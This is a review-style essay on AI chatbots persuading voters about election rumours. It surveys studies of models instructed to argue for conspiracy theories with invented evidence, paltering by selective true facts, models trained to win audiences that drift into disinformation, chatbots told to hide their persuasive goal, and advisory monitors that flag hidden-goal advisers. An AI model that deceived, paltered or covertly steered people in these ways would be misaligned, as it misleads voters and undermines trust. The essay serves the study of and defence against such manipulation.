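Suppose a chatbot accurately tells a voter about complaints that touchscreens flipped votes, the early count in Antrim County that wrongly favoured Biden, and the scanner that malfunctioned in Westchester County. It doesn't mention that the complaints had innocent explanations, that the Antrim count was corrected, or that nearly all voters can review a paper ballot. Every sentence in the message would pass a fact-check, yet the voter would come away believing that the machines are rigged.

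A model may do something similar without any instruction to mislead. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, wrote 160 scenarios in which a person faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised these facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included, but it changed their order and wording. A favourable fact became 4 to 17 percentage points more likely to come before an unfavourable one, depending on the model. The wording also became more flattering, in the way that "just $8,900" sounds better than "$8,900". The experiment measured only the text, not its effect on readers, but an election office might well give a chatbot the same kind of goal, such as "raise confidence in the election".

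Some evidence suggests that paltering can do more harm than unverified claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small, older models that advised people in a simulated marketplace, before and after training that rewards answers people like. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims damaged people's choices about equally. Afterwards, paltering did nearly twice as much damage as before, and clearly more than unverified claims.

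### Four models from early 2026

Study 4 randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models with their developers' normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as instructed | False claims when bunking | Change in belief after bunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
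| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions. But an operator who wants to spread a rumour can choose a different model. The other three were also effective at debunking: belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. Among those three, the model that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, so making more false claims did not obviously help. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these figures describe only the safeguards of early 2026.

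### What people would post

A persuaded person can also persuade others. In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted ratings above 50 as willingness to post, and used five AI models to judge which side each post took.

Truth did have an advantage here. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points. The paper reports that debunking affected posting 28 times as much as bunking did, but the ratio is that high largely because of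 GPT-5.2's behaviour. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, the ratio was about three.

Changes in belief do not explain the gap, since it was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. Other research also suggests that beliefs and actions do not always change together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the AI conversations that most changed attitudes were not the ones that most changed behaviour, such as signing a petition.

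However, Study 4 used mock posts that nobody published, because the researchers considered it unethical to have people spread conspiracy theories. They cite evidence that people's stated willingness to share content predicts what they actually share, but mock posts don't attract likes or arguments. The advantage also applies only to posts by real people. A campaign's operators can publish the rumour from their own accounts as often as they want, even if their audience is reluctant to repeat it.

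### Questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect test of whether truth has an advantage, because some turn out to be true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used 30 questions that each had a correct answer, on subjects such as physics and probability. In the first experiment, 123 students answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

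In the last conversation, the AI always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only when people had been very confident in their first answer. Those people were harder to persuade when they were right than when they were wrong.

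Participants could learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Voters who hear a rumour about voting machines usually don't find out minutes later whether it was true.

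### Corrections outside the laboratory

The most encouraging result in the conspiracy experiments is that corrections worked. Everyone in the bunking groups was told afterwards that the AI might have lied to them, and then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. This lowered belief by almost 18 points in Study 1 and almost 15 in Study 2. Both times, participants then believed their theory less than they had before the first conversation. In Study 4 the researchers also gave this second conversation to people in the debunking groups, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

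A real defender would rarely have such good conditions. Within minutes, everyone who had heard the falsehoods got a correction from an AI that had the full transcript and the first AI's secret instructions. An election office wouldn't know which voters a hostile chatbot had talked to or what it had told them. By the time the office reached them, some might have already voted or repeated the falsehoods to friends.

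The results also apply only to people who began undecided. They don't show whether an AI could win over someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory, or make a committed believer more extreme. The findings still matter because undecided people are a sensible target for a hostile campaign. But if most voters in a county already hold a firm view about its voting machines, they would probably be harder to persuade in either direction.

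Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If an official chatbot taught voters to trust chatbots in general, it could make them more vulnerable to a hostile one.

### When two AIs compete for the same person

In all of these experiments, each participant heard one side at a time. Researchers who study how humans could supervise advanced AI have tested debates in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right.

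Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. They did so either after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or after talking to a single copy that argued for the true side half of the time. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a single advocate. Debate was especially good at keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views changed from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of conversations with a single advocate.

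The single-advocate results are also some evidence that the truth has an advantage. Judges who had been wrong switched 75% of the time when the advocate was right, while judges who had been right switched only 51% of the time when the advocate was wrong. The evidence is weak because the judges in these two cases were answering different claims and may have differed in confidence.

The later paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about debate in an experiment on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person saw only one debate, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advocate. The debate group happened to start lower and so had more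 room to improve, which may exaggerate the benefit.

Hearing both sides may also make people change their opinions less. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to chatbots that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% in a balanced condition. An election office might therefore benefit from making sure voters hear an answer to the rumour, even if its chatbot is no more persuasive than the hostile one.

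It is less clear whether the office should try to speak first. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI product summaries influenced shoppers more when they appeared before customer reviews than after. But in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the AI that spoke second had an advantage when the debaters took turns. The judges in that experiment were also AIs, so the result may not apply to voters.

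Competition could also make the defender less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In their election scenario, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. An election office that kept adjusting its chatbot to change as many minds as possible could have the same problem.

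### How reach can outweigh persuasiveness

The debate experiments gave both sides equal time with every judge, but a hostile campaign has no reason to give its opponents equal time. In a hypothetical county of 100,000 voters, a hostile AI talks to 10,000 undecided voters and the election office's chatbot talks to 1,000 others. Both are as persuasive as the AIs in Study 1. For posts, the example takes the Study 4 estimates at face value, using Claude's for the hostile AI and the average across models for the office's chatbot. The posting balance is the number of people willing to post in favour of the rumour minus the number willing to post against it.

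| | Hostile AI | Election office's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Change in belief per voter reached (points) | +14 | −12 |
| Change in the county's average belief (points) | +1.40 | −0.12 |
| Change in posting balance per 100 voters reached | +14.3 | −46.1 |
| Change in the county's posting balance | +1,430 | −461 |

The hostile AI has the larger overall effect on both measures. The two sides are almost equally persuasive on belief, so the office would have to reach about 11,700 voters to cancel the hostile AI's effect. Reaching about 3,100 would be enough to cancel the effect on posts, because the office's conversations are about three times as effective there. Truth's advantage on posts would still not make up for a tenfold difference in reach.

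The hostile side would also struggle to hold 10,000 such conversations. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot covertly promote a policy view during eight weeks of ordinary use. Because the subject rarely came up, opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

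## Is it better to warn people about persuasion than to persuade them back?

A defender who argues back has to match the attacker's reach and ask voters to accept one AI's conclusion in place of another's. A warning only tells people that somebody may be trying to influence them, and leaves them to decide what to believe. Nobody has to establish the facts first, as they would for a prebunk against a particular rumour. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that corrective chatbots don't leave people better at judging claims for themselves, a weakness that warnings may avoid. But because a warning supplies no facts, a voter who already believes that touchscreens flip votes will probably go on believing it.

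### What people do when they notice persuasion

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people reinterpret a message once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. A voter who thinks a chatbot is a neutral reference may accept its claims about voting machines. If she learns that a campaign instructed it to persuade her, she has a reason to ask what it left out and to think of counterarguments.

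In *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), Wood and Quinn combined experiments on forewarning in two meta-analyses and found that warned people generally resisted an appeal when it came. But when the topic mattered little to them, the warning moved them towards the view they expected the appeal to promote, before they had heard any argument.

People may also think less of a persuader and still do what it urges. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites several studies in which disclosure more readily changed how people rated AI-generated content than what they selected or shared. A good test of a warning therefore has to measure whether people's beliefs or choices shift less, as well as whether they trust the AI less.

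### A short warning about AI in general

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran such a test with 3,208 Americans. In the first experiment, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

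Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They had no detectable effect on trust in generative AI (estimated change of −0.8 points out of 100, interval −2.4 to 0.7).

In the second experiment, one group also learned which side the AI would take. This more specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the general warning is as effective, a platform or an election office could show it to voters without knowing who runs a chatbot or what they want.

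The figure of one half is uncertain because it depends on how the results are averaged. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and type of warning, then averaged the percentages. In scale points, the average shift without a warning was 8.4, and warnings reduced it by an average of 2.1, or a quarter. The two methods give different results because some conversations moved people much more than others. Part of the 8.4-point shift was probably regression to the mean rather than persuasion, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either calculation shows.

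### Telling people what the AI is for

An operator can also disclose what its own chatbot is doing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which a campaign had supposedly sent to promote one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

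| What participants saw | Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| Identity disclosure | 13.1 |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 6.3 |

The identity label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. Even without a label, 98% to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost a third of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

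Disclosing intent halved the shift, and participants responded much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also considered the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. These changes were modest, but they would matter to an election office that depends on public trust.

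People might react less harshly to the office than they did to this campaign. The disclosure revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose, which is a good reason to dislike whoever gave the instruction. An honest office would have no such instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim and its concealment together, so they can't tell how much each contributed to the reaction.

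The speaker's identity can still matter when people don't already know what they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they would discuss their belief with an AI and others that they would discuss it with an "expert", but an LLM wrote the arguments in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about ten points, with no significant difference between the two groups. Among those who expected an expert, 45% clearly took the LLM for a human and 21% suspected an AI.

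A newer study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It used a similar method on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a human. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the comparison is no longer fully random, although those people had started with similar levels of belief. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, and that people have become warier of LLMs. If so, an honest AI label might make a defensive AI less persuasive on certain subjects.

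### Where warnings change little

Intent disclosure seems to work much less well when people have asked for advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, invited 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book and secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". Among participants who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. The share was still 55.5% when the researchers told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant.

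Flattery is similarly hard to warn against. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the banner made little difference to how convinced they were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. The data don't rule out that it reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

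These results are almost the reverse of Orchinik and Rand's, where influence fell but trust did not. One possible explanation is that a warning prompts people to defend political opinions they already hold. A shopper with no favourite book has no opinion to defend, and someone the chatbot flatters hears what they already want to believe. No experiment has compared the three situations directly. If this explanation is right, a warning would protect voters who already have a view about voting machines better than those who have not made up their minds.

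### Do warnings weaken honest persuasion too?

A warning that makes people resist a hostile chatbot could also make them resist an honest one. This would be a serious problem for an election office, because its own chatbot would carry the same warning.

In the most direct test so far, the *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues told believers that the AI would try to change their minds, and debunking still worked. They estimated a probability of 97% or more that it kept at least half of its usual effect. The halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for policy arguments therefore probably does not happen with factual debunking.

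However, the disclosure in that experiment was gentle. The same text described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning was about manipulation and biased information. Orchinik and Rand say their warning may work differently on factual beliefs, and they have not tested it on honest corrections.

A harsher warning does weaken honest correction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to persuade participants of the view most economists hold, and to stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's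 leaders. The message reduced the correction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and lowered trust in AI. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22.1% of those who saw the message reversed their view completely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. Participants who saw the message also wrote and argued more, as participants in the British experiment did after intent disclosure.

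A hostile campaign could exploit this by convincing Republicans that Democrats had built the office's chatbot, or the other way round, without having to win the argument about voting machines. Even so, nearly three quarters of the correction remained after the attack.

In the worst case, a general warning halves honest and hostile persuasion alike. It then helps only if the hostile side is persuading more people. In the earlier example of a county where a hostile AI reached ten times as many voters as the office's chatbot, average belief in the rumour rose by a net 1.28 points. A warning seen by everyone in both groups would reduce that rise to 0.64 points, even though the chatbot would also lose half its effect. If the office had reached ten times as many voters as the hostile AI, the same warning would have halved the office's net reduction in belief.

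Intent disclosure has a different problem because it relies on operators to report their own intent. An honest operator would comply, but a hostile one would lie or say nothing, so the requirement could weaken only the defender. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### A second AI that gives private advice

A warning would do less damage to honest persuasion if it appeared only when somebody was manipulating the listener. Advisory monitors are meant to work this way. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested one with 120 people in *LLM Wardens*. After each chatbot message, a second LLM, the warden, read the conversation so far and either did nothing or sent the user a private note. The note described the suspected manipulation in two or three sentences and suggested how to respond.

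Each participant worked through four tasks with an AI adviser: hiring one of two candidates, giving a coding assistant access to files, choosing a business plan and investing in a fund. The adviser was honest in two tasks, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as steering the user to a fund with high broker fees. About half the participants had a warden throughout.

With a warden, the manipulative advisers' success rate fell from 65.4% of conversations to 30.4%. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. For hiring it was only 19 points and not statistically significant. The warden model was weaker than the model it monitored, which is encouraging for defenders who can't afford the best AI.

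The warden also raised false alarms. In conversations with an honest adviser, the share of people who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. When an honest adviser discussed the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, the warden too often treated this as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged sound advice about the best expected return as possible manipulation. Not every changed decision was clearly harmful, because users who refused an honest request for access to a folder typically offered the specific files instead.

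Whether the monitor does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative. The monitor prevents 35 bad outcomes per 100 manipulative conversations, or 70 in total. It causes 8.6 bad outcomes per 100 honest conversations, or about 69 across the other 800, so the benefit and harm are almost equal. If a bad outcome is equally harmful in both kinds of conversation, the monitor breaks even when 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0), or 19.7%, of conversations are manipulative.

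A successful manipulation and a spoiled honest conversation will often not be equally harmful. If the manipulation is *k* times as harmful, the break-even share becomes 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0*k*). Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which LLMs played the users. In their main simulation, the warden reduced successful manipulation by 22.3 points and success in honest conversations by 14.8, a less favourable trade-off.

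| Cost of a successful manipulation compared with a spoiled honest conversation | Break-even share, human users | Break-even share, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 57% |
| Equal | 20% | 40% |
| 5 times | 5% | 12% |
| 10 times | 2% | 6% |

The figures for human users are rough because they come from about 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without. The 8.6-point loss therefore has a margin of error of around ten points either way. If harm in honest conversations counts the same as harm in manipulative ones, the true break-even share could be anywhere from near zero to about 35%.

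If only one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, a successful manipulation would have to be about 24 times as harmful as a spoiled honest conversation for the monitor to be worth using. That may be realistic for a request to open all of someone's private files, but hardly for a choice of restaurant. It would make more sense to turn the monitor on when an unknown chatbot contacts someone about an election than to leave it running all day.

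An election office has a further reason to worry about false alarms. The honest advisers in the study had no position to push, whereas a debunking chatbot argues persistently for one conclusion. A monitor might easily flag that persistence as manipulation. Nobody has tested this, and a useful trial would test the same monitor on a hostile chatbot and on one like DebunkBot.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, the browser tool with the animated dog, with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation using a chatbot that used manipulative patterns at ten points. Participants without the tool followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. With live alerts that they could dismiss, this fell to 53.7%. The share who picked a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated fell from 50% to 13%.

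The alternatives were less successful. Participants who had to write a reply to each alert before continuing followed the steering 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who only read a briefing beforehand. Neither result differed significantly from the group without the tool, although with 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants rarely reported manipulation themselves, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. The live alerts changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, so people might be no safer after switching the tool off.

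About a third of the dismissible alerts came at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show how such alerts would affect an honest conversation.

### Do people stop noticing warnings?

All these experiments measured a warning's effect on people the first time they saw it, or over a single session. Research on computer security suggests the effect could fade quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something repeated. *When information security depends on font size* reports that habituation can even affect people's response to a new warning if it resembles familiar ones.

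Users may be especially likely to ignore AI warnings, because the same notice can appear under every answer regardless of the risk. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users then treat it as background text. They may also read a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, in which case the warning would increase their trust instead of limiting it.

Warnings can remain useful even as people get used to them. In experiments on mobile payments, *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that fraud warnings still slowed people down and interrupted their routine. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that disclosing intent may become less effective with repeated exposure, and no one has measured how well a persuasion warning works the twentieth time someone sees it. An election office would do better to show its warning only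 in the weeks around a vote than all year. An advisory monitor has an advantage because it rarely issues alerts, but each false alarm gives users another reason to ignore the next alert.

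## Do the effects survive outside experiments?

Most participants in persuasion experiments read a warning or talk to a chatbot because a researcher pays them to. In ordinary life, a message has to reach people and get their attention before it can persuade them. Survey experiments guarantee the first two steps and measure the third, but an election office would have to manage all three.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

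Velez and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the whole chain. They built an AI assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it in the summer of 2026. Participants first spent four weeks using it for tasks such as planning trips, to get used to it and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

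In the stealth group, 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instructions allowed this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. A control group of 1,106 used the assistant without these instructions. The other 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

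The team chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs or money. They expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, UBI never came up in conversation for 40% of the stealth group.

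| Shift towards the side the AI argued for | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One open argument moved people about ten times as far as two months of quiet hints, whose effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

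The subject rarely came up, but that explains only part of this gap. Among people who had a persuasive conversation because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many chances to raise UBI did not change their views any more than others did. The hints were probably too weak, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of their effect may also have faded before it was measured, whereas the team measured the overt conversation's effect straight afterwards.

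Users in the stealth group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, which would make the persuasion easier to detect.

This is reassuring about hidden attacks through popular chatbots but discouraging for defenders. If an AI company agreed to slip remarks about paper ballots into unrelated conversations, it would probably change few minds and might lose some trust. Open persuasion works much better, but voters have to agree to the conversation, and it is hard to get them to. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and offered payment, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. An election office might do better, because a single conversation takes much less commitment than a three-month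 study.

The experiment covered one policy that few people feel strongly about, which should have made persuasion easier. But the team deliberately kept the hints restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. The experiment also measured attitudes to a policy rather than beliefs about a factual claim, and evidence may change such beliefs more durably. The team cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted.

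Voters may also be more likely to ask about a rumour than about UBI. But Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting.

### Prebunking videos as adverts

An advert can reach viewers who haven't raised the subject themselves. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) paid to show two short inoculation videos, made with Google's Jigsaw unit, before other videos on YouTube. One explained emotional language and the other false dichotomies, in which a speaker pretends there are only two options. Over 15 days, YouTube showed the adverts to about 5.4 million Americans, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds.

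Within a day, YouTube asked a random 30% of those viewers to name the trick in a made-up post. It asked similar users who had not seen a video the same optional question. Viewers recognised the trick about 5% more often. This effect was just below the smallest one the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Each view cost about five cents. If 5% means five percentage points, which roughly fits the reported effect size, the campaign cost about a dollar for each additional person who could name the trick a day later.

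That is cheap, but the comparison has weaknesses. Only about 4% of the viewers YouTube surveyed responded. Viewers could also skip the advert, so those who watched for 30 seconds may already have been more attentive than the control group. Because every test post contained a trick, the result can't show whether the videos also made people suspicious of honest posts.

A later experiment tested whether the video about emotional language changed what people posted and shared on Twitter. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two campaigns, in 2021 and 2022, that aimed the video at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation and showed a matched group an unrelated video. The researchers found no meaningful change in posting or sharing. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the posts with links in each group led to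 unreliable sites.

However, Twitter's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen an advert, and the researchers did not know which ones. If the video had made those users share 10% fewer unreliable links, the total for the whole group would have dropped by less than 1%, which is easy to miss. So although the $15,563 campaign produced no visible change in the targeted audience, the video may still have influenced the users who saw it. The researchers also found statistically significant effects in opposite directions when they compared different numbers of hours before and after the campaign began, so a field study that reports only one time window, chosen after the fact, deserves suspicion.

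Better targeting might not be enough. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier experiments directly asked people to look for a trick. People scrolling through a feed get no such prompt, and the researchers found that inoculation had only limited effects in that setting.

Google has since run much larger campaigns, such as one before the 2024 European elections. It reached an enormous audience, but nobody has shown that those viewers believed or shared fewer falsehoods during the campaign.

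### Replies to individual posts

A public reply reaches someone just after they post, and an LLM can tailor it to what they wrote. The best field test concerns hate speech rather than false claims. In the summer of 2024, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, 2024) used accounts that looked like those of ordinary people to reply once to users who had posted hateful content on X. The study included 2,664 users.

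Some users received a fixed reply, and others received one that Meta's Llama 3 had written for their post. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts can have consequences, for instance for the user's reputation. A control group received no reply. The researchers then tracked all the users for two weeks.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Further hateful posts per user |
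|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 |
| Fixed message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 |
| Fixed message, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 |
| AI-tailored message, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 |
| AI-tailored message, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 |

Only the fixed warning significantly reduced the number of hateful posts, by about one per user. The AI-tailored warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the fixed one, and users who received the AI's appeal to empathy were less likely than the control group to delete their post.

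This is weak evidence that AI replies do harm. The main analysis contained 18 comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance. The difference between the two warnings also stopped being significant when the researchers allowed for different effects on paying subscribers. But there was no sign that tailoring helped, although tailored arguments worked well against conspiracy theories when DebunkBot used them in the laboratory. DebunkBot's participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs at length, whereas these users got a single public rebuke from a stranger. Bär and colleagues suggest that some users may have recognised the text as AI-written and resented it.

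Other work is more encouraging. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested replies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic Twitter messages and found that asking senders to take a minority's perspective reduced hate speech. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) concludes that tailoring replies can help after all, but recommends human review and letting users opt out.

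An election office would also care about how a reply affects everyone else who reads the thread. Bär and colleagues measured only the behaviour of the person who wrote the post, so a reply that annoyed that person could still have informed other readers.

### AI-written Community Notes

X attaches corrections to posts on a much larger scale through Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-written when it shows them to raters, and human ratings still decide which notes appear.

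The use of AI writers grew quickly. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes in the first seven months. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company behind X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single system run by the company was writing 52% of all displayed notes by June 2026. These notes seem to add to human ones rather than replace them. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined, and no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a displayed note.

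It is harder to establish whether the AI's notes are better. The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human ones. But AI writers choose which posts to work on, and X lets them submit more notes if their earlier ones did well.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between 1,614 notes that the researchers' own AI writer published over three months and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all called the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones, although the difference was smallest on the right. X still displayed only 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. Among people who had rated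 every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

None of these studies measured whether readers believed the notes. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after it received a note, but a note has no effect until it appears. R Street Institute found that AI notes took a median of six hours to get a verdict, about as long as human ones. The false video about James Talarico spread so quickly that many viewers would have seen it before a note appeared six hours later.

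Political rumours are a particular problem because the algorithm holds back notes that only one side finds helpful. An accurate note about voting machines could stay hidden because Republicans and Democrats disagreed about it. In R Street Institute's data, X displayed only 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, though that was nearly three times the share for human notes.

The system also depends on very few writers. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A consistent blind spot in one of them would affect a large share of all corrections on X.

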